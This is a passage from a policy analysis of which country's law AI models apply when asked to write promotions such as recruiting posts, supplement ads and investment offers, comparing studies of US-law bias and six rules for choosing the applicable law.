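The models' behaviour therefore depended much more on the language of the question than on where the developer was based. Under the single-answer instruction, the Chinese models chose US law for English prompts more often than the American models did (81% against 70%). This is evidence against the theory that American company lawyers are the main cause, because DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, presumably don't employ American lawyers to write their policies. The training data explanation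 fits better, but Wang and Suresh don't claim a cause, since translation and hidden instructions from the companies could also matter.

The prompts were bare phrases, whereas a real user would often give more clues. But a request to draft an advertisement may resemble the single-answer condition more than the relaxed one. A chatbot can explain that pyramid scheme laws vary, but it can't easily write one recruiting post that compares four legal systems.

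Mor-Lan and colleagues found that AI models often gave American answers even when questioned in other languages. They asked 32 models 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the legal drinking age, in 12 languages. Of the responses to the non-English questions, 50% included the American answer. If the models had favoured no country, about 26% would have matched it by coincidence.

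This seems to contradict Wang and Suresh, who found that models used a US framework for at most 6% of Chinese prompts in any condition. Most of the difference probably comes from what the researchers counted. Mor-Lan and colleagues counted every response that offered the American answer as an option, even alongside the correct local one. These unnecessary additions occurred in 17.5% of responses. In 6.5%, the American answer replaced the local one, as when a model answered a French question about the signing of "the constitution" with the date of the US Constitution. Unnecessary additions are irritating but fairly harmless, while replacement is worse for a seller, who would see only the American rule.

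The figures are lower for real questions. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small version of Gemini 3.1, drawing on a set of 3,077 English questions that people had put to chatbots. About 9% of the answers used American laws, institutions or norms even though the question gave no sign of a country. With web search on, the figure was 13%. Many of the questions, such as which foods are high in protein, hardly depend on law, so the rate for legal questions could well be higher.

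### Accuracy from place to place

Naming the country doesn't completely solve the problem, because models may know American law better. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) turned 100 posts from a legal advice forum into short scenarios and set each one in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for an applicable law, and lawyers checked the 900 answers. The summary of the law contained an error in 45% of the answers for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. The rate of serious errors was 24% for Los Angeles and 46% for Sydney.

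These models date from late 2024, and current ones very likely make fewer mistakes. It is harder to say whether the gap between places has closed. Within Sydney, the models were wrong in about 39% of the answers that cited Australia's national employment statute. They cited the state's tenancy statute 32 times and never got it entirely right. This suggests that models make more mistakes on laws that fewer people write about online, which would put countries smaller than Australia at a disadvantage.

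*AUTOLAW* (2025) found something similar with Singapore's rules. The models it tested detected between 3% and 52% of violations written to be hard to spot. So a company that tried to follow local law everywhere would follow it unevenly. Some of what looks like American arrogance may come from gaps in the models' knowledge of other countries' law, though a user in Singapore gets the same bad answer either way.

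### Do refusals change with the country?

*Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of unlawful requests. It covers ten models, two of them tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and uses 5,747 requests for help built from Chinese and American court cases. GPT-4o avoided helping in about 57% of cases from each country. Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided helping more often in the Chinese cases (82% against 67%), while OpenAI's o3-mini did so more often in the American ones (71% against 60%).

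Seven of the twelve model versions did better on the Chinese cases than on the American ones, the opposite of what we would expect if they had learned to refuse only what American law forbids. But the two sets came from different crimes and different courts, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the country. Most of the offences, such as smuggling, are also crimes in both places. Illegal gambling is a better test because countries disagree about it. On average, the models avoided helping with it less than 60% of the time in both sets, which suggests general laxity more than adherence to either country's law.

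Other studies found that the language or nationality in a prompt sometimes affects whether a model refuses, but they covered topics far from sales law. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), two Russian models refused questions about political figures most often when the questions were in Russian. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) also covered political content but concluded that refusal patterns did not differ across countries. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) asked models to describe emotions from the point of view of people of different nationalities, and Llama 3.2 refused most often for countries in the Asia-Pacific region. No law forbids describing how an Iraqi feels when a friend insults someone, so that difference looks more like a stereotype than an attempt to comply with the law.

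A small experiment on court work shows how difficult a proper test would be. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) used prompts that sound dangerous but are mostly harmless. On illegal topics, Llama 3.1 refused 35% of the French versions and 33% of the German ones. When the researchers added an opening mentioning a supreme court, those rates rose to 62% and 61%. Mentioning a court affected the results far more than switching languages did. A researcher who added "under Indian law" to a request would have to check whether the model was reacting to India or just to the word "law".

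### The nearest measurement on fraud

None of these studies varied the country while asking for help with a recruiting post, a supplement claim or an investment promotion. The closest one about fraud is *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026). In 3,360 conversations, seven models advised imaginary investors on 12 opportunities, ranging from index funds to schemes with mathematically impossible returns. None of the models endorsed a fraudulent scheme in its first answer, while people in the same role endorsed 13% to 14% of them. Results varied more when investors pushed back, and GPT-4o mini weakened its warnings considerably.

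Powdthavee took the definition of fraud from American, British and Singaporean regulators, and didn't vary where the investor lived. This hardly matters for the clearest cases, because guaranteeing impossible returns is fraud under any of the laws discussed earlier. The results are good evidence that models recognise what all these laws count as fraud, but they provide almost no evidence about whose law models use where the laws differ.

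*CrossLex* (2026) compares how China, California and Germany deal with 55 legal issues, including consumer protection and criminal law, and includes wrong answers that deliberately swap one place's rule for another's. Researchers could adapt this design to fraud by presenting the same pay plan as coming from Shanghai, Berlin and Los Angeles, and recording whether the model helps, warns or refuses.

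### When American law is looser, and when it is stricter

The table shows what would happen if a model applied American law to people elsewhere.

| Request | American rule | Local rule | What the model would export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting post for a plan that pays on recruits' purchases, Shanghai | Often lawful if the purchases reflect real demand | Unlawful | Permission |
| "Supports joint health" for glucosamine alone, Berlin | Lawful with adequate evidence | Unlawful | Permission |
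| Public post seeking wealthy investors for a software company, London | Lawful if the company verifies that every buyer qualifies | Usually a crime unless an authorised firm approves the post | Permission |
| Advertisement to ordinary customers for contracts for difference, London | Firms generally can't sell them | Lawful for a licensed firm with the required warnings | Prohibition |

In the first three rows, the American rule would give people less protection than their own legislators chose for them. The usual picture of a prudish American company forbidding what other countries allow therefore leaves out a lot, although four examples can't show whether US law is more often stricter or more lenient overall.

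The influence of US law is also harder to notice when it leads the model to help than when it leads the model to refuse. The London broker sees the refusal and can complain or try another product. The seller in Shanghai gets a well-written post and has no reason to suspect a problem until the authorities impose a fine. People who read the post don't know that it reflects an American assumption.

Using US law can also export American permissiveness, which sometimes benefits American businesses. This gives critics a better argument than the one about prudishness. China banned all direct selling in 1998, then allowed Amway, Avon and other foreign companies to continue under restrictions after American trade officials objected. The US government was openly asking China to make room for an American business model, but a chatbot that treats multi-level selling as normal could have a similar effect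 without anyone intending it.

### Replies to the charge

Other countries also ban lying for gain, so refusing to help with plain scams, such as writing a phishing email, doesn't impose an American judgment on India. But that shared ban doesn't justify applying American views on when purchases by recruits in multilevel marketing count as real sales, or on how much evidence a supplement seller needs. Even a deception rule that most countries share depends on what a reasonable consumer would understand, and a model may assume that consumer is American.

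Another reply is that using a country's legal concepts differs from applying its authority. Countries often borrow legal ideas from each other. India's new criminal code keeps a definition of cheating that British officials wrote in the nineteenth century, and that definition is Indian law now because India's Parliament enacted it. Similarly, a model could use the FTC's deception test as a checklist for an advertisement in Madrid without treating the FTC as Spain's regulator.

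That seems right for drafting advice. It fails when the model tells the seller in Mumbai that the plan is legal because it would be legal in the United States. That is a false or at least unsupported claim about Indian law, even if the American test is called a borrowed concept. The comparison with India's code also has a weakness, because India's Parliament decided to keep the old definition and can change it, while nobody in India chose the chatbot's definition.

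AI companies in America have to obey American law in their own conduct. But Congress generally limited the rules behind the ban on contracts for difference to activity with a significant connection to American commerce. A model that refused to help the London broker reach British customers would probably give the American rule a wider reach than Congress did.

A free-market reply is that a private company may decline any work it likes, and users can go elsewhere. A newspaper, for example, can refuse lawful advertisements without imposing its judgments on anyone. This is a fair defence of refusals as long as users have real alternatives, but it doesn't address the case of the seller whom the model wrongly helped. Switching to a Chinese model also might not get an English-speaking user away from American law, because the Chinese models in Wang and Suresh's test usually chose it too when they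 had to give a single answer in English.

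## Which rule for choosing the law works best?

The best of six plausible rules for choosing the law is probably for the model to refuse to help with deception anywhere and also follow the permission rules of the audience's country. This usually gives the same answer as following the audience's law, but a model can apply it with less knowledge of foreign law, and it gives governments less power to decide what counts as fraud. Its main weakness is that some permission rules are unjust, and it is hard to say in advance which ones a model should ignore.

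### Six rules and five requests

1. Developer's home law. The model applies the law of the place where the company that trained it is based.
2. User's law. The model applies the law of the place where the person making the request is.
3. Audience's law. The model applies the law of the place where the people who will read the promotion are.
4. Strictest law involved. The model refuses if the developer's, the user's or the audience's law forbids the promotion.
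5. Shared core alone. The model refuses to write knowingly false or misleading claims that matter to the recipient's decision and aim to obtain money or property. It ignores all other national rules.
6. Combined rule. The model applies the shared core everywhere and adds the permission rules of the country where the audience is.

Suppose a California developer's model receives five requests. An American direct seller wants a post recruiting people in China into a supplement company whose multi-level pay plan is lawful in the United States. A British-licensed bookmaker wants to advertise online football bets to people in India. An Indian manufacturer wants a German advertisement for an Ayurvedic remedy that "eases indigestion after heavy meals". The recipe comes from an officially listed text, but nobody has tested it in a trial or registered it in Germany. A licensed British broker wants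 to offer contracts for difference to ordinary Americans, with the usual warning about how many customers lose money. Finally, a fund manager, the only one of the five who is lying, wants a fact sheet showing invented returns.

| Rule | Recruitment post, US to China | Betting, Britain to India | Remedy, India to Germany | Contracts for difference, Britain to US | Invented returns, anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
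| Developer's home law | Help | Refuse | Refuse without scientific evidence | Refuse | Refuse |
| User's law | Help | Help | Help | Help | Refuse |
| Audience's law | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse until registered | Refuse | Refuse |
| Strictest law involved | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse, even if registered | Refuse | Refuse |
| Shared core alone | Help | Help | Help, if the text says the claim rests on tradition | Help | Refuse |
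| Combined rule | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse until registered | Refuse | Refuse |

"Refuse" means declining to write that promotion for that audience. The model could still offer the direct seller a post for Americans.

The audience's law and the combined rule look very restrictive in the table only because the audience's country forbids each of the first four promotions. If the British broker wanted to advertise to British customers instead, the model could help under both rules. It would still refuse under the home-law and strictest-law rules because of the American ban.

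### Why the answers differ

The recruitment post is lawful under American law if recruits really want the products, but China forbids paying sellers based on their recruits' sales. Even someone who thinks the Chinese ban goes too far can see a problem with following the user's law here, because it protects the American seller, who needs protection least. Anyone in China who joined and then persuaded others to join could face a fine of at least 100,000 yuan. The seller would face much less risk, since Chinese authorities would have trouble collecting a fine in the United States.

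In the betting case, the home-law rule gives the same answer as Indian law by coincidence. California has not legalised sports betting, for reasons that have nothing to do with India. If California's voters legalised it, the model would start writing betting advertisements for people in Delhi, although nothing in India had changed. British law doesn't settle the question either, because the Gambling Commission licenses companies to serve people in Great Britain and has no authority to decide whether Indians should be able to bet.

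The indigestion remedy may meet India's standard of proof, but it doesn't meet the FTC's. Germany might register it because it has long been used, but forbids advertising medicines that lack the required approval. If the manufacturer registered the remedy in Germany, the advertisement would be lawful in both Germany and India, but the strictest-law rule would still block it because the developer is American. The United States would then have a veto over a sale between an Indian company and German customers.

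The remedy also shows what a model misses if it applies only the shared core. An advertisement that says "traditionally used for indigestion" can be honest, but registration also involves checking that the product is safe. Robert Saper and colleagues (2008) bought 193 Ayurvedic medicines online and found detectable lead, mercury or arsenic in about a fifth of them. A manufacturer may not know that its tablets contain lead, and changing the advertisement wouldn't make them safe.

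In the case of contracts for difference, the home-law rule gives the right answer only because the developer and the audience are in the same country. The advertisement would be acceptable under the shared core because it openly warns that most customers lose money. American law treats that warning as insufficient, and because the customers are Americans, their legislature seems entitled to decide how much protection they get.

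### One country deciding for everyone

The strictest-law rule is attractive because it matches what a cautious lawyer would often recommend. A user who sends one promotion to three countries may have to obey the laws of all three, so following the strictest is safer.

The difficulty is deciding which laws are "involved". If a public post involves the laws of every country where somebody can read it, India's ban on advertising money games could stop a rummy site from advertising in Manchester. China's direct-selling rules would end multi-level recruiting posts in Ohio, and the American rule on contracts for difference would bind brokers in London. Any legislature could tighten the rule for the whole world, but if one loosened its own law, the model would still have to follow the strictest law left. The government that most dislikes a product would therefore have a strange amount of power over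 it.

A narrower version would count only the countries the user is targeting with the promotion. A post for both Spain and China would have to satisfy both countries' laws, or the model could write a separate post for each. This seems sensible, but it is the same as applying the audience's law to two audiences.

### What advertising platforms do

Advertising platforms have faced this choice for much longer than AI companies. Google's rules for gambling advertisements come close to the combined rule. A bookmaker must apply for certification, show that it holds the licence the target country requires, and target only places where Google accepts gambling advertisements. In the United States, Google decides some of this state by state. Its ban on misrepresentation, however, applies in every country.

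Google's practice shows that a large company can follow local permission rules in at least one complicated trade. To do this, Google has to keep its list of countries up to date, check licences, and react when a country such as India changes its law.

Other platforms have preferred a single worldwide ban. Facebook's advertising policies have for years prohibited promoting business models that offer quick pay for little investment, listing multi-level marketing as an example. In December 2020, TikTok banned content promoting multi-level marketing, along with Ponzi and pyramid schemes. A worldwide ban is easy to apply, but it stops honest sellers from promoting the business in places where it is legal. Facebook's ban was also stricter than American law, which permits multi-level marketing, so a company based in the United States doesn't necessarily apply American rules worldwide.

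A rule with the same wording everywhere can still protect people unequally. In November 2025, Reuters reported, based on internal documents, that Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta banned advertisers only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged suspected advertisers below that threshold higher prices. According to one document, managers had decided to act only when regulatory action was impending. Meta called the 10% estimate rough and too broad, and said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% over 18 months.

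A second Reuters investigation, published that December, reported that Meta's efforts varied between countries. Meta verified advertisers in Taiwan after the government required it and threatened fines, but it did not extend full verification worldwide. In Japan, staff searched Meta's public advertisement library for terms regulators were likely to use and removed the scam advertisements they found. Meta replied that this also removed the advertisements from its platforms. That is a fair point, but it doesn't explain why staff started with the searches regulators would make.

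Meta's written rules banned scams everywhere, so the unequal treatment did not come from a disagreement about what fraud is. Meta gave people more protection if their regulator could cost it money. AI companies have a weaker incentive to tolerate fraud, because Meta earned money from each advertisement, while a subscriber pays an AI company about the same whether or not the model writes a scam. But AI companies could still spend most of their testing on countries with active regulators. A developer that adopts the shared core should therefore measure whether its models apply it equally to requests aimed at people in different countries, such as Germany and Kenya.

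### Is law more legitimate than a company's values?

TikTok banned multi-level marketing on its own judgment, and a developer could write its model's fraud rules the same way. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that law is usually a better source of limits. It mainly concerns AI agents, systems that carry out work on a computer for someone, and says that agents in high-stakes settings such as government should refuse illegal orders.

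O'Keefe and colleagues start from the problem that an AI system that reliably does what its user wants will also help a dishonest user, so it needs some further limit. Developers can limit the system by giving it ethical values, but other people may reasonably object to the values they choose. In early 2024, for example, Google's Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943, which led to complaints that the company's employees were building their politics into its products. O'Keefe and colleagues think law is less open to this complaint. They write that "in a republic it nevertheless has the greatest legitimacy of any single source" of values, because elected representatives enact it and independent courts review it.

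They also give three practical reasons: people agree much more about where to find the law than about where to find correct ethics, legal rules tend to be clearer than moral ones, and courts can settle disputes over what the rules mean.

The argument about legitimacy depends heavily on the words "in a republic". O'Keefe and colleagues support it with the design of the US Congress, whose two chambers answer to different groups of voters, so that a new law needs broad agreement. This gives Americans a good reason to accept American law, but it gives none to the supplement seller in Mumbai, who can't vote for Congress. For people in India, the same argument supports Indian law, so it counts against the home-law rule.

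The argument's implications are less clear for China, where people can't vote out the officials who wrote the direct-selling regulations. Those regulations have a weaker claim to democratic legitimacy than an Indian statute, but American law has no democratic claim on people in China at all. The case for following the Chinese rule has to rest on something other than democracy, such as the fines that recruits would face. The practical advantages of law apply better to China, since its regulations are published and fairly specific about what sellers may earn.

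We also can't use the legitimacy argument to choose between the user's law and the audience's when the two live in different democracies. When a British broker approaches American customers, neither side has had a vote on the other country's financial law. The audience's law still seems preferable, because the broker chose to approach Americans and can stop, while the Americans did nothing to place themselves under British law.

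O'Keefe and colleagues end with a research agenda of ten questions. The second is which laws an AI system should have to follow, and they answer that it matters far more for an AI to refrain from murder and respect the Constitution than to refrain from jaywalking. None of the ten is about which country's laws should bind it.

Their discussion of uncertain law comes closest. They suggest that an AI might predict how a court would rule, and compare this with how American federal judges handle unsettled questions of state law, by estimating how that state's highest court would decide. A model could similarly predict how an Indian court, rather than an American one, would judge an advertisement aimed at Delhi. But this method requires knowing whose law applies, which the federal judge already knows and the model often doesn't.

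More than forty scholars attended a later workshop on the same proposal. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) repeat the claim about democratic legitimacy and note that many tests of legal AI are limited because law varies by jurisdiction. They don't address which jurisdiction's law a model should follow when several could apply.

O'Keefe and colleagues think central parts of criminal, constitutional and basic tort law matter more than niche rules, and they are unsure when AI systems outside government should have to follow the law at all. The law against fraud is clearly central, while a ban on an unregistered indigestion remedy is closer to a niche rule. Their argument therefore supports the shared core more strongly than it supports local permission rules.

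### International agreement on deception

If the shared core were just an American idea with a neutral name, applying it everywhere would be another version of the home-law rule. International texts are a reasonable way to check whether it is, since governments with very different legal systems had to agree on them.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, has the most directly relevant definition. Its *Guidelines for Protecting Consumers from Fraudulent and Deceptive Commercial Practices across Borders* (2003) cover practices that harm consumers or are about to. They give three examples: misrepresenting material facts, including by implication, in a way that significantly harms the economic interests of the people misled; failing to deliver what consumers have paid for; and charging consumers' accounts without authorisation.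 The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

The *United Nations Guidelines for Consumer Protection* (2016), published by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, have the backing of a much wider membership because the General Assembly adopted them. Under the guidelines, businesses should avoid deceptive practices and give consumers complete, accurate and not misleading information. Each country should set its own priorities for consumer protection according to its circumstances, and businesses should obey the laws of the countries where they operate.

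The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, is narrower because it is a criminal treaty. Under Article 13, countries that join must punish people who cause a loss of property by deceiving someone through a computer system. The deception has to change what the victim does, and the offender must dishonestly intend to gain from it. The convention takes effect only after 40 countries have joined.

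| Text | Deception | Intent | Loss | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared core | Misleading claim that matters to the decision | Knowledge that the claim is false or misleading, and an aim of obtaining money or property | Not required | No |
| OECD guidelines, 2003 | Misrepresentation of material fact | Not mentioned | Significant detriment, or an imminent threat of harm | No |
| UN consumer guidelines, 2015 revision | Deceptive practices; misleading or incomplete information | Not mentioned | Not required | No |
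| UN cybercrime convention, 2024 | Deception about facts that changes what the victim does | Required | Loss of property | Yes, for countries that join, once in force |

All three texts condemn deceiving people for money, but they don't share one definition. The two consumer texts don't mention the seller's state of mind, while the criminal text requires both intent and loss. A buyer who pays a fair price because of an invented return would therefore have a complaint under the UN consumer guidelines, but probably wouldn't count as a victim under the cybercrime convention.

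None of these texts specifies whether a country should allow multi-level commissions, online betting or contracts for difference. The UN consumer guidelines leave such choices to each country, as long as it doesn't use consumer protection to shield domestic businesses from competition. The combined rule works in roughly the same way, with one standard of honesty for everybody and local decisions about what people may sell.

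The consumer texts also weigh against choosing the user's law or the home law. UNCTAD's guidelines define a consumer "regardless of nationality". The OECD warns that dishonest businesses set up in one country to harm people in another, and asks its members to work towards letting their agencies act against domestic companies that deceive foreigners. A model that relaxed its standards for foreign readers would be useful to those businesses.

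This agreement has limits as evidence. The OECD guidelines let each agency refuse cooperation that conflicts with its country's laws, interests or priorities, and China and India are not OECD members. American influence is also easy to find. When the OECD agreed on earlier guidelines for online commerce in 1999, the FTC commissioner who led the US delegation said they reflected "many core elements of current U.S. consumer protection law". But India has punished cheating since the nineteenth century, long before the FTC existed, so the core did not simply come from the United States. The details, such as how much evidence a supplement seller needs, are more suspect.

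### Is the shared core too thin?

Used on its own, a definition of fraud that most countries accept would leave out much of what they rightly forbid. It would let the model advertise an untested medicine or a very risky investment as long as nobody lied.

Adding local permission rules deals with much of this, but not with honest mistakes. A post that honestly repeats a wrong income figure falls outside the core, although it would still be misleading under EU law. A model can narrow this gap by pointing out that the figure has no source. A seller who then insists on using it can no longer claim to have been unaware of the problem. Ignoring what the seller knows, as the OECD's definition does, would be simpler still for drafting.

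Stricter local deception rules are harder to fit into the combined rule. Quebec protects a "credulous and inexperienced" consumer, so a letter that meets the shared core could still be illegal there. The audience's law works better here than the combined rule, provided the model knows Quebec's law and knows that the letter is going there. Models make many mistakes about the law of smaller places, so this advantage may be small in practice. Careful drafting also helps, because a letter that puts its conditions next to its headline would probably satisfy both standards.

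Some harmful promotions are truthful and legal. A lender might honestly advertise a ruinous interest rate to people who have just lost their jobs, in a country that doesn't cap interest. Neither the core nor a permission rule would stop this. But the definition of fraud doesn't have to cover everything a model should decline to write. Kolt and colleagues describe legal compliance as a minimum, to which developers can add other limits, and Anthropic already bans predatory lending separately. A developer that wants to refuse the loan advertisement should say the loan is exploitative. Calling it fraud would be inaccurate and would stretch the word to cover whatever the company disliked.

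### When local law is unjust

The most serious objection to following the audience's law is that governments sometimes use fraud charges against their critics. In 2014, a Russian court convicted the opposition politician Alexei Navalny and his brother Oleg of defrauding companies that had paid the brothers' firm for delivery services. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2017 that Russian courts had stretched the law so far that the brothers could not have foreseen the charges. In 2022, another Russian court sentenced Navalny to nine years in prison, largely for fraud. Prosecutors claimed he had stolen donations to organisations that investigated official corruption.

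Suppose a supporter had asked a chatbot to write a post inviting readers in Russia to donate to those investigations. If the model followed the audience's law, it might treat the post as part of a fraud, because a Russian court had said so. Under the shared core, the question would be whether the post misled donors about how the organisation would use their money. If the organisation spent it on investigating corruption, the post would be honest, whatever the court called it. This is the strongest reason to prefer the combined rule to the audience's law, even though the two agree on all five cases in the table.

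The combined rule doesn't fully solve the problem, because a government can use a permission rule instead. Russia declared Navalny's foundation extremist in 2021, which made funding it a crime even if every appeal for donations was truthful. A model that followed all local permission rules would refuse to write the post.

One way to limit this is to count only permission rules about selling goods, services and investments. The model would follow India's ban on advertising money games but not Russia's ban on supporting an opposition group. It should still warn the supporter that publishing the post or donating could lead to prison, since punishment can be just as harmful when the law is unjust.

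On the wider problem of which laws an AI system should follow, Kolt and colleagues think it is clear that a well-designed system would not comply with laws supporting genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are less sure about laws that are unfair in more ordinary ways, and they warn that an AI system that chooses which laws to follow could weaken the rule of law. One response they consider is to use internationally recognised human rights as the test. The cybercrime convention has a similar safeguard, since under Article 6 nothing in it permits the suppression of rights such as free expression. Groups including Human Rights Watch nevertheless opposed the convention, partly because they expected repressive governments to use its powers against critics. A human rights test would also depend on the people applying it, and in an AI company those people would again be judging other countries'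 laws.

Most commercial bans don't require such judgments. China's ban on private bookmakers protects a state lottery as well as gamblers, and some people will think it unfair. But if the model obeys the ban, a foreign bookmaker loses some customers, while people can still criticise the government. When following a doubtful rule does so little harm, it makes sense to leave the decision to the country concerned.

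A model could also apply ordinary laws too thoroughly. Participants in the law-following workshop pointed out that people often resent perfect enforcement, even of traffic laws they support, and that automatic compliance could revive rules that legislators never expected anyone to apply strictly. If a country's officials have ignored an old advertising ban for decades, a model that refused every request covered by the ban would be stricter than the government. A refusal is much milder than a fine, since people can still write the advertisement themselves, but a warning would probably be enough for rules that nobody enforces.

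The distinction between commerce and politics is also hard to draw in some cases. A ban on advertising contraceptives regulates the sale of a product, but it also restricts what people can learn about their own health. A model could follow the ban by declining to write the advertisement and still provide most of the information by answering readers' questions about how contraceptives work and where they are legal. A clinic that could reach its patients only through advertising might reasonably think this compromise gives up too much.

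## What can a model do when it does not know where the parties are?

A model that doesn't know where the parties are can still handle most promotions sensibly. Location matters only for permission rules, the part of the combined rule that varies with the audience's country. The model can therefore correct or refuse a false claim wherever the parties are. If the promotion is truthful, the model can help when a ban seems unlikely, and otherwise ask where the readers are or say which countries the draft is unsuitable for.

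### What the model can see

AI companies usually know which country a customer opened an account in or pays from, but they may not tell the model. People also move, travel and hide their location, and a business may register every account at its headquarters. If the model runs inside another company's product, the account belongs to that company. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model in such a product can't tell whether a user separate from the business exists.

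An operator's instructions are better evidence because somebody wrote them deliberately. A direct-selling company, for example, can state that all its sellers work in Mexico. But that statement doesn't cover the sellers' followers, and it becomes wrong if the company expands to Colombia and nobody updates the instructions.

The language a user writes in is an unreliable guide to which country's law applies. Wang and Suresh warn that immigrants, international students and others often write in the language they find most comfortable, which may not be the language of the country whose rules they need. English speakers outside the United States can also get the wrong law. Wang and Suresh cite a report of accountants correcting AI advice that had applied American tax rules to Canadians. For a promotion, the language of the draft is more informative than the language of the request, because the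 readers have to understand the draft. If a user asks in English for a post in German, most of the readers are probably in Germany, Austria or Switzerland, but a post in Spanish could be for readers in any of about 20 countries or for Spanish speakers in Texas.

Currency signs can also mislead. Mexicans write pesos with the same sign that Americans use for dollars, so "$2,000 last month" in the recruiting post might mean a little over 100 US dollars. A model that guesses the wrong currency gets both the country and the size of the claim wrong. Place names in the draft can help, but an invitation to a meeting in Valencia could be for the one in Spain, Venezuela or California.

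The user's statement is usually the best evidence of where the parties are, although users tend to mention where they live but not where their readers live. A user can also lie to get a post the model would otherwise refuse to write.

The audience is the hardest party to locate because its members take no part in the conversation and may not see the post until weeks later, after strangers have shared it. AI companies' instructions can also direct a model's attention to the other parties. OpenAI tells its models that legal constraints may depend on context, and gives the locations of the developer and the user as examples. Still, the user can often find out where the audience is. Instagram, for instance, shows professional accounts which countries most of their followers live in, so a model can reasonably ask a seller where their readers are.

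### Technical ways to identify the law

Kolt and colleagues suggest determining the jurisdiction from real-time location data, information about the user or deployer, and legal agreements that specify a jurisdiction. To help the model apply the right law, they propose a regularly updated knowledge base for each jurisdiction, which the model can consult while answering, and jurisdiction rules in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request) or in the software around the model. They also call for testing whether systems identify the right jurisdiction in practice.

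Location data would help most with rules that protect the user. For an advertisement, it mainly shows where the copywriter is rather than where the readers are. Agreements are worse evidence of whose law applies, because they usually settle which law governs disputes between the people who signed them. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), an analysis of AI providers' terms, found that DeepSeek's terms named only Chinese law wherever the consumer was, while those of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft named Irish law. A model that relied on these documents would apply Chinese or Irish rules to a post for people in Spain.

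A model may also confuse which court can hear a case with which country's law decides it. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) points out that an AI system has to separate these two questions. A Texas court might hear a claim under Spanish law, so a system that correctly identifies the court could still check the advertisement against the wrong rules.

A model can ask where the parties are, which is simpler than inferring it. *Intelligent Legal Assistant* (Yao, Zhang and Huang, 2025) describes a legal question-answering system that makes users select their location first, then asks about other missing facts. This suits someone with a legal problem of their own, but a version for advertisers would have to ask where the ad's readers are instead.

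Knowledge bases are most useful for details and recent changes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models' worst failures were in exact recall, such as naming the right article of a recent statute, not in legal reasoning. One of the lowest-scoring questions concerned a tax ruling issued after the models were trained. Similarly, an older model might not know about India's 2026 ban on advertising online money games.

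Looking up the law doesn't fix everything, though. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law across 17 fields, giving models legal text, rather than none, raised their scores by only 0.8 to 2.4 points. General web search didn't reliably remove American assumptions either. When Ceron and colleagues turned it on, those assumptions became significantly less common only in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the small model in their test.

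### How accurate are models once someone names the country?

The best recent evidence comes from *CrossLex*, which tests models on the same facts under Chinese, Californian and German law. In the easiest task, the model is given one jurisdiction and has to pick the right conclusion from several options. In the hardest, it has to match each jurisdiction to the right conclusion from a shared pool.

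| Model | One named jurisdiction | Matching all three jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 43.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 40.5% |

Asking for the country is well worth it if the scores in the middle column carry over to advertising, but those scores are probably too high. The researchers kept a question only if three other AI models agreed on the answer, and two of those, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, are closely related to models in the table. This would have removed many questions that such models find hard. The questions were also multiple choice and covered three large, well-documented legal systems.

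The matching scores may understate the models' ability. Llama 3.3, a much older model, matched California to the right conclusion 78% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-5.6. Llama is unlikely to be better at Californian law, so the format of the task may explain part of the gap. Even so, a model seems more likely to mix up countries' rules when it compares several in one reply than when it deals with one at a time. Giving models relevant legal sources brought only limited gains in answers that were both correct and properly cited.

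Curran and colleagues found a way to spot likely mistakes by putting each legal question to a model ten times and counting how often the most common answer came back word for word. The more often that answer recurred, the less likely the model was to misstate the law (a rank correlation of -0.89). The pattern was weaker for GPT-4o, and the models tested were from late 2024. An operator could still use the method for unfamiliar countries, with roughly ten times the computation, and have the model flag its answer as uncertain when the ten responses disagree.

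None of these tests gives the model a promotion written in one country for readers in another and checks whether it chooses the readers' law. Such a test would be the most useful one for fraud policy, but nobody seems to have published one.

### Help, refuse or ask?

Suppose the recruiting post is truthful, but the model thinks there is a 30% chance that the readers' country bans it. If the model helps and there is a ban, readers may join an illegal scheme and the user may face a fine. If the model refuses and there is no ban, an honest seller loses some useful help. Suppose the first mistake is twice as bad as the second, so their harms are 2 and 1.

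If *p* is the chance of a ban, the expected loss is 2*p* from helping and 1 − *p* from refusing. Helping is better when 2*p* is less than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is below one third. At 30%, the expected loss is 0.6 from helping and 0.7 from refusing, so the model should help, by a narrow margin.

Suppose asking the user a question adds a loss of 0.1 in time and irritation. If the user always knows the answer and the model always knows the law, the model makes no mistakes and the total loss is 0.1. Asking would then be the better choice for any *p* between 5% and 90%.

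More realistically, suppose one user in five can't say where the readers are, and the model helps them as before. For everyone else, suppose the model misjudges the local law one time in ten. The total rises to about 0.32, still roughly half the total for helping without asking.

The model could also write the post with a condition, such as "China bans recruiting posts like this one, so don't use it for readers there." Suppose the condition prevents half of the unlawful uses but causes irritation that counts as a harm of 0.05.

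| Response | Calculation | Expected cost at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Help | 0.3 × 2 | 0.60 |
| Refuse | 0.7 × 1 | 0.70 |
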